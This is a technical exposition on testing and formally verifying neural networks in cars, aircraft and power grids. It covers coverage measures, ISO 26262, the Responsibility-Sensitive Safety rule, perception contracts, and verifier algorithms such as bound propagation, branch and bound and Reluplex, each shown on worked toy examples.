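The code's only decision, apart from when to stop each loop, is whether the sum is negative. In the toy grid, a test at a demand of 100 MW gives a sum of −48, which the code sets to zero. A test at 200 MW gives 50, which it keeps. The two tests cover every statement and every branch, and both answers are exactly right, but neither test reveals the overload at 300 MW.

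Larger networks need even fewer tests. If a layer has two units, one computing d − 150 and the other 150 − d, a demand of 100 MW gives sums of −50 and 50, so a single test exercises both outcomes of the comparison. In a layer with thousands of units, almost any input will do so. If the programmer replaces the "if" with a library function that returns the larger of two numbers, one test covers all the code, whatever the signs.

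Full coverage does not prove a conventional program correct either, since a wrong constant can go unnoticed in well-covered code. But a programmer who wants a car to behave differently in rain usually writes a branch for rain, and a coverage tool will show if no test has run it. A neural network has no such branch. It handles rain with the same comparison it uses for everything else, applied to different numbers, so code coverage cannot show whether its behavior in rain has been tested.

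The strictest of the standard measures is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, which DO-178C requires for the most critical aircraft software. It applies to decisions that combine several conditions. Suppose a car brakes if there is an obstacle and the car is moving, or if someone presses an emergency button. Two tests are enough for branch coverage, one that brakes and one that doesn't. MC/DC also demands evidence that each condition can change the outcome on its own, with the others held fixed. Four tests can do it:

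| Obstacle | Moving | Button | Brakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | yes |

Rows one and two differ only in the obstacle, rows one and three only in the movement, and rows two and four only in the button. These four rows are half of the eight possible combinations for this rule. With ten conditions, as few as 11 of the 1,024 combinations could be enough, which is why MC/DC is popular. But the comparison in a ReLU layer has just one condition, so MC/DC, the strictest measure in the standard, is the same as branch coverage there.

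### Coverage measures made for networks

Researchers have tried to measure test coverage over a network's units instead of its code. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao, Yang and Jana proposed neuron coverage, the share of units whose output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one test. They showed the need for such a measure with ten randomly chosen inputs, which ran all of the code in every network they examined but activated fewer than 34% of the units.

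Sun, Huang and Kroening adapted MC/DC to neural networks in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They treat the sign of a unit in one layer as a condition and the sign of a unit in the next layer as a decision. Two tests cover this pair of units if the first unit changes sign between them, no other unit in its layer does, and the second unit changes sign as a result. This criterion is much more demanding than neuron coverage, because two adjacent layers of 100 units each contain 10,000 pairs to cover.

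Neuron coverage is a weak requirement because a single activation is enough to cover a unit. The toy network has one unit, so the test at 200 MW, which activates it, gives 100% coverage without revealing the overload. The unit behaves acceptably at some inputs above its threshold and dangerously at others, and neuron coverage does not distinguish between them.

DeepXplore found thousands of wrong answers, including some in which a simulated car would have steered into a guard rail. It searched for inputs on which several networks trained for the same task disagreed, and it also tried to raise neuron coverage. Disagreement shows that at least one network is wrong, but it is harder to see what coverage contributed. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li, Ma, Xu and Cao argued from preliminary experiments that the faults credited to coverage measures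 came mostly from searches designed to provoke errors, not from the coverage itself.

Larger studies have found similar results. Dong and colleagues (2019) compared 25 metrics across 100 networks and found little correlation between coverage and robustness, and improving one did not help to improve the other. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested more directly whether higher coverage makes tests better in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They added a term to existing attack algorithms that pushed the generated tests towards higher neuron coverage. Higher coverage was associated with fewer defects found, less natural inputs and a bias towards certain outputs.

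These experiments mostly used image classifiers and deliberately altered inputs, so they leave open whether neuron coverage might help on a small control network with a dozen inputs. They are still enough to rule out treating coverage as a sign that testing has gone far enough, which is how a safety engineer would most like to use it. Low coverage can reveal that a test set is narrow.

### ISO 26262 method by method

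Part 6 of ISO 26262, which deals with software, covers far more than coding rules and coverage. Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 methods in its 2011 edition, from naming conventions to system-level tests. They then asked how many of the verification and testing methods still apply if a component lacks either a specification or an implementation that people can interpret, both of which the standard assumes.

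Their score weights each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. For a given ASIL it is

S = Σ C(m) · R(m) / Σ R(m)

where the sums run over all the methods m of one type. R(m) is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one, and C(m) is 1 if the method still applies and 0 if not. The standard's four mechanisms for handling errors show how the arithmetic works, although they are not among the methods scored. At ASIL D, two of them (graceful degradation and independent redundancy) have weight 2 and the other two have weight 1, for a total of 6. If redundancy were impossible, the score would be 4/6, or 0.67. Salay and Czarnecki averaged the scores over the four ASILs, which hardly differed.

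| Condition | Verification methods | Testing methods |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, interpretable implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification, uninterpretable implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Without a specification, about half of the testing methods and half of the verification methods can't be used, because a test needs a correct answer to compare with. Without interpretability, almost all testing methods still work, since testers can run a component they do not understand. But three quarters of the verification methods can't be used, because reviewers can't walk through a table of weights as they would code.

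A network that sets generator output belongs in the second row, since engineers can specify the limits on each power line. A pedestrian detector belongs in neither row, because it has no full specification and nobody can read its weights. Salay and Czarnecki give no score for that case, but it can't exceed the worse figure in each column, 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

The 0.97 score is somewhat doubtful. It would be lower if the standard's code-coverage measures, which carry more than 3% of the weight, had counted as inapplicable. Salay and Czarnecki judge that these measures do not apply directly but that similar ones, such as neuron coverage, can achieve their intent. Later evidence makes this judgment look optimistic. More generally, the score counts methods that engineers can carry out, whether or not those methods reveal much about a network.

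These scores do not cover coding rules. The 83 methods include eight topics for coding guidelines, such as strong typing, style guides and low complexity, and ten principles for designing software units, such as avoiding recursion and limiting pointers. Salay and Czarnecki found that the eight topics are not directly relevant to a trained model and that the ten principles fit it poorly. If the component being assessed is the inference code instead, it can satisfy nearly all 18. A safety case could then accurately list those as met without containing any evidence about what the network does.

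An earlier assessment, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), left out the eight guideline topics. It found that about 40% of the 34 techniques for individual software units did not apply to a learned unit. For example, "No multiple use of variable names" has no counterpart in a network, while fault injection works well because testers can break links or change weights at random and observe the effect. Practitioners had reached a similar view. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, ran workshops with Swedish automotive experts and reported that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of" deep networks, naming source code reviews and exhaustive coverage testing as techniques that do not carry over.

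Salay and Czarnecki would still let carmakers use neural networks, but they proposed a rule for the start of a project. If a programmed component can acceptably meet a safety requirement, engineers must program it. Conventional code that processes radar and lidar signals would detect any obstacle within ten metres, and only telling pedestrians from other obstacles would need a neural network. The rule is sensible for perception but awkward for the grid, where equations completely specify optimal power flow and engineers use neural networks for speed. Whether the rule allows such a neural network depends on whether a correct program that takes too long counts as acceptable.

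They also noticed a conflict that adjusting the methods cannot remove. Under ISO 26262, every failure on a known test case is serious at every ASIL, because programmers can fix any software error they find. But trained networks normally get some test cases wrong, and engineers accept this error rate much as they accept a small rate of random hardware failures.

The second edition of ISO 26262, published at the end of 2018, extended its scope to trucks, buses and motorcycles, but its software part is still written for software that people program. A separate document, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), sets rules for learned components in cars. Aviation's equivalent, ED-324, was still an unpublished draft when Aït-Aïssa and colleagues wrote in 2026.

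The 0.26 score is the one most likely to change in a new assessment. In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki could cite only early work on proving properties of networks, and they thought engineers would need to understand an implementation to interpret the results. Verifiers have improved much since then, and an engineer who receives "d = 300" as a counterexample can act on it without understanding the network's weights. Formal verification is one of eight methods that the standard lists for checking a software unit, so the score would rise modestly, and only for components that have a specification to verify.

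## What can be specified about a learned component

A verifier can prove only precisely written statements. For conventional software, engineers usually decide what a program should do before programmers write it, and ISO 26262 assumes this order. Engineers often choose machine learning because they can't write such a statement. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of a classifier of animal pictures. It is extremely hard to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and with such a definition a neural network would probably be unnecessary.

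Other learned components, such as the ACAS Xu networks and those for optimal power flow, replace a calculation that engineers can already state exactly. Before training starts, engineers therefore have a complete specification to verify the network against.

### The pedestrian problem

A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is a list of three million numbers. To specify a pedestrian detector fully, an engineer would need a formula over those numbers that is true when the image contains a pedestrian and false otherwise, and nobody has such a formula. A rule such as "has two legs" doesn't help, because no number stands for a leg, and the rule would exclude someone in a wheelchair or half hidden by a parked van. Salay and Czarnecki cite evidence that rules only partly capture human categories, and that people also need examples to define them.

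A training set gives the right answers for a finite list of images and does not define them for any others, so it is not a specification. A specification can cover infinitely many inputs, for example by stating that a power line carries at most 150 MW for every demand from 10 to 300 MW. Dangerous situations are also rare, so the training set may contain few of them, and road conditions can come to differ from those in the set over the years. Correct answers on every training image show only that the network works on those images, so engineers cannot treat training as a form of verification.

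Engineers can still write partial specifications. They could require that a pedestrian detector never report a pedestrian five metres tall, and that a detection not disappear when the image shifts by one pixel. Both requirements are reasonable, but a detector that never reports anyone meets both.

### Six kinds of property

Most properties that people prove about networks have the same general form, which *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) writes as follows:

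for all x in X: ψ(N(x))

Here N is the network, X is the set of allowed inputs, and ψ is a condition on the output. The table lists six useful kinds of property, some of which extend this form.

| Property | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output bound | for all x in X: a ≤ N(x) ≤ b | At motorway speed, a steering network never turns the wheels by more than 5 degrees |
| Monotonicity | for all x, x′ in X: if x ≤ x′, then N(x) ≤ N(x′) | A higher landing speed never shortens an aircraft's predicted braking distance |
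| Local robustness | for all x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε: N(x) and N(x₀) give the same label | A speed-limit sign keeps its label when no pixel changes by more than 1% |
| Physical limits | for all x in X: c(x, N(x)) ≤ 0 | In the toy grid, demand minus the expensive station's output never exceeds 150 MW |
| Agreement with a reference model | for all x in X: −δ ≤ N(x) − R(x) ≤ δ | A generator setting stays within 2 MW of the exact calculation |
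| Closed-loop safety | for all s₀ in S₀ and all t: sₜ is not in U, where sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, N(sₜ)) | A car never drifts more than half a lane's width from the centre of its lane |

The norm ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change in any single entry between the inputs x₀ and x. The function c measures how far a physical limit is exceeded, R is the reference model, and δ is the permitted error. In the last row, s is the state of the physical system (for a car, its position, heading and speed), S₀ is the set of starting states, U is the set of unsafe states, and F is a model of how the state changes.

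The toy network from the first section shows why the choice of property matters. It sets the expensive station to max(0, 0.98d − 146) for a demand of d megawatts. Over demands from 10 to 300 MW, its output stays between 0 and 148 MW, within the station's 150 MW capacity. The output never falls as demand rises, and it stays within 2 MW of the correct setting. A verifier would prove all three properties, yet the network would still overload the line at 300 MW. Engineers can make the third property guarantee safety by allowing for the error. If the reference model holds the line to 148 MW and the network stays within 2 MW of that model, the line can never carry more than 150 MW.

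Monotonicity involves two runs of the same network. Most existing verification tools read properties in a standard language called VNN-LIB, whose original version could not express a property involving several runs (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). Version 2.0, released in 2026, can express such properties and also accepts several networks in one property, so a second network can serve as the reference model. Some imprecision remains because a VNN-LIB property refers to a separate file that contains the network, and the format of that file, ONNX, still has no formal definition of what its operations mean (*VNN-LIB 2.0*, 2026).

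Closed-loop safety differs from the other five because it depends on F, so a proof holds only for systems that behave as F predicts. Closed-loop safety requirements can also include time limits. Bollig gives the pattern "whenever a variable reaches a critical threshold, it soon falls back below it". A grid operator might require the frequency to return above 49.8 hertz within 30 seconds of any drop below that level.

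### How a true property can mislead

Local robustness requires a network to give the same answer for every input close to a chosen input x₀, whether or not that answer is correct. If a network labels a picture of a pedestrian as a shadow, a verifier may well prove that it labels every similar picture as a shadow too. A detector that answers "no pedestrian" to every image is robust everywhere. Any network that gives two different answers must switch between them somewhere, and pictures close to the switch fail the property, so engineers require robustness only around chosen pictures. They can replace the network's answer N(x₀) in the formula with a human's label, so that a consistently wrong network fails the property, but the proof then covers only the immediate surroundings of labelled pictures.

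A small bound on the change in each pixel covers few of the changes that worry a driver. A 1% bound allows faint noise and a slight change in brightness. A sticker on a sign can turn a few dozen pixels from black to white, and low sun can do the same to a large part of the picture. Raising the bound to 100% would include the sticker, but also every other possible picture, and no useful network gives them all the same label. Ordinary camera movement can also quickly exceed a pixel bound. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a camera turns through 10 degrees and one pixel in a picture of a traffic sign goes from black to white and then to grey. The turn changes only one angle, but the smallest pixel bound that contains it allows huge numbers of pictures that no camera would take.

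On a grid, the output side of a specification is usually exact, because generator and line limits are given in megawatts. The range of loads over which those limits must hold is a choice, and it can determine whether the proof succeeds. In the toy grid, the neural network is safe from 10 to 200 MW and unsafe above that. A range based on past demand may leave out next summer's heatwave. A very wide range may include demands that no generator setting could meet, which makes the property false for every neural network.

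The choice is harder with many towns. If an engineer lets each of 100 towns vary by 20% independently, the specification includes the case in which all 100 reach their maximum at once. Real demand may never do that, but a network could fail the proof because of it. A cap on total demand removes this case, though someone must justify the cap. The cap is a linear constraint across several inputs, which Ladner and colleagues list among the things the first version of VNN-LIB could not state.

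### A formal rule for driving

No self-driving car can meet the specification "never collide". A car surrounded by others on a busy motorway has no escape if one of them swerves. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, points out that a car can avoid such situations only by staying off the road. The paper instead proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which requires that a car never cause a collision and that it allow for reasonable mistakes by others. RSS expresses five common-sense rules mathematically. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, or force its way when it has priority. It must also take care where it cannot see far, and avoid any accident that it can avoid without causing another.

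For the rule about hitting from behind, RSS defines a minimum safe distance D to the car ahead:

D = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B)

The rear car travels at speed v and the front car at speed u. The rear car takes time ρ to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car brakes at a rate of at most B. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance.

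Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), the response time is half a second, and a is 0.3 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the rear car brakes at 0.6 g or more and the front car at no more than 1 g, the safe distance is 12.5 + 0.4 + 59.5 − 31.9 = 40.5 metres.

A car that comes closer than D must make what RSS calls a proper response. It may accelerate at up to a until the response time is over, and must then brake at b or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. If the front car brakes harder than the rear one, then once their speeds are equal the front car stays slower, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at the start or the end, and the formula for D ensures that some gap remains at the end. Every dangerous period thus begins at a safe distance and ends without a collision, so by induction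 the car never hits the one ahead. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) confirmed the result with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) places no conditions on how a car's software works, so engineers can also require it of a learned controller. If the controller is a network whose three inputs are the gap and the two speeds, part of the rule becomes an input-output bound. The network must order braking of at least b whenever the gap is below the safe distance D and the response time has passed.

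The objections mostly concern the assumptions. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), a study supported by Intel, which then owned Mobileye, found that the formula can fail when the rear car has better brakes. If the rear car brakes at 1 g and the front car at only 0.3 g, with other values unchanged, the formula gives a safe distance of zero because the rear car would stop sooner. But for the first half second the front car is slowing down while the rear car may still be speeding up, so they would collide before either stopped. The corrected formula gives 1.4 metres. The original proof covers only cases in which the front car can brake harder, and Strauss and Mitsch make this an explicit precondition, so neither proof is wrong, but neither shows that the original formula is safe in other cases.

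The choice of parameters matters much more in practice. Koopman and colleagues tabulate safe distances for two cars at 25 metres per second, which range from 1.4 to 727 metres depending on the braking assumptions. If ice reduces the rear car's guaranteed braking to 0.05 g, the safe distance in the example rises from 40.5 to 695 metres. If the front car might stop almost instantly, for example by hitting a fallen boulder, the distance on a dry road rises to 72 metres. No car can keep the worst-case distance in ordinary traffic, so its software has to assume some level of grip. Grip can change halfway through an emergency stop, and slopes, bends and hot brakes also reduce braking.

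Mobileye's researchers acknowledge that a large value of B makes the assumptions safer but the driving more timid. At the extreme, the car treats every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. They want regulators to set the values. *VLM-CASE* (2026) cites calibration studies in which values fitted to average human drivers could be too lax in bad conditions and too cautious in good ones. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing conditions into many narrow regions, such as flat dry road or icy hill, and proving safety separately in each. The uncertainty is then about whether the car has identified the right region, which is a statistical question. This seems more honest than using a single set of values, although the proof's usefulness depends on how well the car recognises conditions such as ice.

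RSS also assumes that the gap to the car ahead is known. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that if the perception system doesn't detect that car, nothing guarantees that the following car will avoid hitting it.

### Specifying perception indirectly

Researchers who can't define a pedestrian or a lane in pixels have tried to specify the circumstances in which the camera takes its pictures. Camera movement is the cleanest case. When a camera views a flat surface from two positions, exact geometry relates the two pictures, and Durand and colleagues write the relation as a table of nine numbers:

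H = K(R − tnᵀ/d)K⁻¹

H maps each point in the first picture to its place in the second. K describes the camera, and R and t give its rotation and shift between the two positions. The direction and distance of the surface are n and d. The engineer specifies a range of movement, such as a turn of up to 10 degrees, and the method computes guaranteed limits on each pixel's value at every angle in that range. A verifier can then check whether the network's answer stays the same throughout the range.

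This specification is in physical units, so an engineer can compare it with the shake of a real camera. It assumes a flat surface, an unobstructed view and known lens distortion. Traffic signs, road markings and runways roughly fit these assumptions. Pedestrians are not flat, so for them the method covers only rotations of a camera that stays in one place. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) uses geometric changes in a similar way for controllers that act on images.

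Weather is harder to describe. A standard optical model of fog replaces each pixel's value p with kp + (1 − k)f, where f is the brightness of the fog and k shrinks as the object gets further away. Varying a single number, the fog's density, then generates a family of pictures, and a verifier could check them all. But the model needs the distance to every point in the scene, and it assumes even fog and even light, with no headlights shining into the fog. Durand and colleagues class lens flare and snow as more complex changes that their geometry does not cover.

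A more ambitious approach is to train a model of the camera. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz and Corso (2021) do this for an aircraft that steers by camera as it taxis along a runway. They trained a generative network to turn the aircraft's state into a plausible image of the runway, and connected its output to the controller's input. The combined network takes a few numbers instead of thousands of pixels, so existing closed-loop tools can verify it. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) applies the idea to emergency braking in cars.

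The proof then holds for the images the generator can produce. Whether these include what the real camera will see must be checked empirically, and the generator is itself a learned component without a specification. According to *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), designers of generative networks encourage variety in the images, whereas verification needs a tight set of physically realistic ones.

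Perception contracts avoid images altogether. A contract specifies, for each true state of the vehicle, how far the perception system's estimate may be from the truth. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a function M from each state x to a set of permitted estimates M(x), with two conditions:

- Conformance: for all states x and environments e in the stated ranges, the estimate h(x, e) lies in M(x).
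- Correctness: the closed loop meets its safety requirement whichever estimate from M(x) the controller receives.

Correctness involves only the controller and the physics, so engineers can prove it with established methods. Conformance contains everything that is difficult about the camera and the network, and Li and colleagues estimate it from samples. If a share q of n sampled images conforms, then with confidence 1 − α the true share is at least

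q − √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

Estimating the violation rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence requires about 15,000 images. If all of them conform, the rule of three gives a tighter bound of one violation in 5,000 images. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 5,000 in about eight minutes. The violation rate isn't a crash rate, because neighbouring pictures are not independent and one bad estimate seldom causes a crash. The bound is also far less certain than a correctness proof, and it holds only if the samples resemble real use.

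Contracts are still useful because they separate the proved part of the argument from the measured part and show where the measured part is weak. Li and colleagues studied a system that lands an aircraft by camera from 2,300 metres out. They identified lighting conditions in which landing was provably safe under the contract, and warned that a low sun could break the safety requirement.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, used the same idea during driving. In simulated cruise control, they worked backwards from each estimate to the range of true states that could have produced it, and had the car act on the riskiest state in that range. Their method prevented 33 of 45 safety violations and lengthened journeys by an average of 2.8%. They suggest that the other 12 may have occurred because their contract, learned from data, did not cover the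 real errors.

Contracts work best for errors of degree, such as a lane position that is 20 centimetres off. In one of the simulated scenes, the network did not detect the vehicle ahead. A contract that permits this must allow the estimate "no vehicle" when a vehicle is close. A controller that relies on that estimate alone can be safe only if it also brakes on an empty road. Engineers must then either add another sensor or forbid missed detections in the contract, which brings back the original problem of showing that the network never misses a vehicle.

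### Why grids and small controllers are easier to specify

A dispatch network takes loads in megawatts as inputs, and a cruise controller takes a distance and two speeds. Engineers can say what a range of these values means, measure whether real conditions stay inside it, and explain to a regulator why they chose it. The limits on the output come from equipment ratings or mechanics, and equations connect them to the inputs. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) makes a similar distinction among vehicle controllers. Those that receive structured quantities such as position and velocity are usually small and relatively straightforward to verify, while few studies deal with camera images directly.

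The full power flow equations are more complicated than the toy grid's subtraction, but they are also explicit. For a camera, the engineer has to specify the set of images and the correct answer for each, and has no formula for either.

A good specification can still omit something that matters, as the ratings of the Ohio power lines omitted the trees. A cruise controller also needs a sensor to measure the gap to the vehicle ahead. Radar measures distance directly, and engineers can bound its error by calibration. If a camera and a neural network measure the gap instead, the controller's specification is still exact, but whether its input is right depends on a component that nobody can fully specify.

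## How a proof about a neural network is computed

Once engineers have written a precise specification, a verifier can try to prove it for every allowed input at once. The methods are easiest to follow on a network small enough to check by hand. This one has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which can each take any value from 0 to 1, and two ReLU units:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 and h₁ = max(0, z₁)

z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = max(0, z₂)

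y = h₁ + h₂

The specification is that y never exceeds 1.2. This is true because the maximum of y is 1, but a verifier has to prove it for infinitely many pairs of inputs.

### Bounds that hold for every input

The method that takes the least computation is interval arithmetic, which does the network's calculation with ranges instead of numbers. Since x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, z₁ and z₂ lie between −1 and 1. The ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove that y never exceeds 1.2. Urban and Miné describe the same technique for conventional programs, where it is one of the simplest forms of abstract interpretation, the theory behind Astrée. The analysis may overestimate what a program can do, but any limit that holds for the overestimate also holds for the program.

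Interval arithmetic overestimates y because it treats the two units as independent. h₁ can equal 1 only if x₂ is 1, and h₂ can equal 1 only if x₂ is 0, so no input produces the total of 2. Linear bound propagation keeps track of this dependence by bounding each unit with a straight-line formula. If a unit's input z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, its output never rises above the line that joins the two ends of the curve:

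max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

Here l = −1 and u = 1, so each unit is at most (z + 1)/2. Adding the two bounds gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = x₁ + 0.5

The x₂ terms cancel, because raising x₂ lifts one bound by as much as it lowers the other. Since x₁ is at most 1, y is at most 1.5. That improves on 2, but the proof still fails. The line is least accurate at z = 0, where the ReLU gives 0 and the line gives 0.5. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, for example, h₂ is 0, so the line's extra 0.5 is the whole error.

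α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 verification competition, is built on this method. In a deeper network it starts from the output and substitutes one layer's bounds at a time until only the inputs remain, so that cancellations like the one in x₂ survive. If a later layer multiplies a unit by a negative weight, the verifier needs a lower bound on the unit as well. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies below the ReLU, and some slopes give much tighter results than others. Kaulen and colleagues describe how the tool improves such choices by gradient ascent, a relative of the procedure that trains networks, running on a graphics processor. A badly chosen slope makes the bound looser but never wrong, so the tool can stop adjusting at any moment and still have a valid bound.

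### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound removes the error by splitting the problem into cases. A ReLU unit is inactive if its input is zero or less, when it outputs 0, and active if its input is zero or more, when it outputs its input. The unit is exactly linear in each case, so the verifier no longer needs the loose line.

Suppose the verifier splits on h₁. If h₁ is inactive, y equals h₂, which is at most 1. If h₁ is active, it equals x₁ + x₂ − 1, and the line for h₂ gives

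y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ − 1) + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.5

This still reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1, so the verifier splits this case again, on h₂.

| Case | Formula for y | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ inactive | h₂ | 1 |
| h₁ active, h₂ inactive | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 |
| h₁ active, h₂ active | 2x₁ − 1 | 1 |

Every allowed input falls into at least one of the three cases, and y is at most 1 in each, so the proof is complete.

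None of these bounds needed the condition that defines its case, such as z₁ ≤ 0 in the first row. In larger networks that condition often matters, because the worst point of a bound may lie among inputs outside the case. α,β-CROWN therefore adds −βz₁ to the upper bound, where β ≥ 0. The added term is never negative for inputs in the case, so the bound remains true for them. When β is positive, the term is negative for all other inputs, which may lower the bound's maximum over the whole input range.

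Interval arithmetic and linear bounds are sound because they never give a limit that y can exceed. Without splitting, they are incomplete. In the example, the bound of 1.5 cannot settle the true claim "y is at most 1.2" or the false claim "y is at most 0.9", which fails at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so a result of "unknown" doesn't tell an engineer whether the network is safe. Branch and bound is complete because, after enough splits, every unit is linear in every case. A linear program (the problem of maximising a linear formula under linear limits) then gives the exact maximum for each case. If every maximum is within the limit, the claim holds. Otherwise, the linear program also gives an input that breaks the limit, and the verifier can run the network on that input to confirm.

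Some tools split the inputs instead. Kaulen and colleagues report that PyRAT, from the French research organisation CEA, does this for smaller networks and splits units on larger ones. In the example, cutting the range of x₁ at 0.5 and 0.75 and recalculating the ranges of z₁ and z₂ in each slice gives upper bounds of 0.67, 0.9 and exactly 1.2. The largest bound equals the limit, so the proof succeeds. A limit of 1.1 would need thinner slices near x₁ = 1. For a limit of 1, slicing the inputs would never finish, because some slice always contains a point where a unit switches and the line overshoots. The three cases in the table prove that limit at once.

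### The same problem as a mixed-integer program

Engineers can also hand the problem to a general-purpose optimiser, by writing the network as a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, used this method for networks that classify the state of a power grid. Each ReLU unit gets a variable r that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. With the bounds −1 and 1 on each unit's input, the worked example becomes:

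- maximise h₁ + h₂
- h₁ ≥ 0 and h₁ ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 1
- h₁ ≤ r₁ and h₁ ≤ x₁ + x₂ − 1 + (1 − r₁)
- h₂ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ x₁ − x₂
- h₂ ≤ r₂ and h₂ ≤ x₁ − x₂ + (1 − r₂)
- x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, r₁ and r₂ equal to 0 or 1

The limits force h₁ to be 0 when r₁ is 0, and to equal x₁ + x₂ − 1 when r₁ is 1. The optimiser returns a maximum of 1, which proves the claim.

Optimisers usually first let r₁ and r₂ take fractional values, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. The two upper limits then allow the largest h₁ when r₁ = (z₁ + 1)/2, where both equal (z₁ + 1)/2. This is the straight line from linear bound propagation, and the first answer is again 1.5. The optimiser then fixes r₁ at 0 and 1 in turn, which is the same split as before.

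Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis advise making bounds such as −1 and 1 wide enough never to exclude a real value and otherwise as narrow as possible. With −10 and 10, the first answer would be 10.5 instead of 1.5, and in a large network the optimiser would have to split many more cases to correct this. Bounds that are too narrow are worse. With −0.4 and 0.4, the program would exclude, without warning, every input that pushes z₁ or z₂ outside that range. The optimiser would then report a maximum of 0.8 and appear to prove the false claim that y is at most 0.9.

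Checking that a network's label does not change takes one more step. For a grid classifier with one score for "safe" and another for "unsafe", Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis minimise the safe score minus the unsafe score over every operating point within a distance ε of a known safe one. If the minimum is above zero, no point in that region gets the label "unsafe". They count a tie as unsafe.

### Searching for a counterexample

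Reluplex (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made it possible to prove properties of networks with hundreds of units. It searches for an input that violates the specification and reports a proof if none exists. The tool extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear programs. It gives each ReLU unit two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows their values to break the ReLU relation. It repairs violated limits and mismatched pairs one by one, and splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only after several repairs of that unit have failed.

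In the worked example, the solver looks for an input with y of at least 1.2. Each unit outputs at most 1, so the other must output at least 0.2. Both units must therefore be active, which makes y equal to 2x₁ − 1. Reaching 1.2 would then need x₁ = 1.1, which is outside the allowed range. No counterexample exists, and the solver finishes without splitting any unit. It needs fewer cases than the table because it assumes a violation and works backwards from the output, while the earlier bounds used only the input ranges.

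Katz and colleagues often found that, on real networks, tighter bounds settled all the remaining units after about 10% had been split. When a split leads to a contradiction, the solver works out which earlier guess caused it. If the eighth nested split fails because of the fifth, the solver can abandon the sixth, seventh and eighth together.

They also compared their prototype, Reluplex, with existing solvers on eight simple questions about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, with a four-hour limit for each. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three in about a second each, apparently the ones that needed no splitting, and ran out of time on the other five. Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each. The tools date from 2017, and Gurobi used a plain encoding without later techniques for tightening bounds. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, combines the same kind of search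 with bound propagation. NeuralSAT adds a technique from general logic solvers. It records the cause of each contradiction as a new rule, so it never repeats that combination of guesses.

### Computing the set of possible outputs

Reachability methods compute the whole set of outputs that the allowed inputs can produce, and then check whether any of it lies in forbidden territory. The tools differ mainly in how they describe a set. PyRAT and CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, use zonotopes, which are shapes made by adding line segments to a centre point. In the example, the allowed inputs are x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5a and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5b, where a and b vary independently between −1 and 1. The inputs to the units are then z₁ = 0.5a + 0.5b and z₂ = 0.5a − 0.5b. A zonotope cannot have a bend in it, so the tool encloses each ReLU in a straight band and adds a new variable for the position within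 the band:

h₁ = 0.5z₁ + 0.25 + 0.25c, and likewise h₂ = 0.5z₂ + 0.25 + 0.25d

with c and d also between −1 and 1. The sum is

y = 0.5 + 0.5a + 0.25c + 0.25d

which ranges from −0.5 to 1.5. The upper end matches linear bound propagation, and for the same reason, since b has cancelled.

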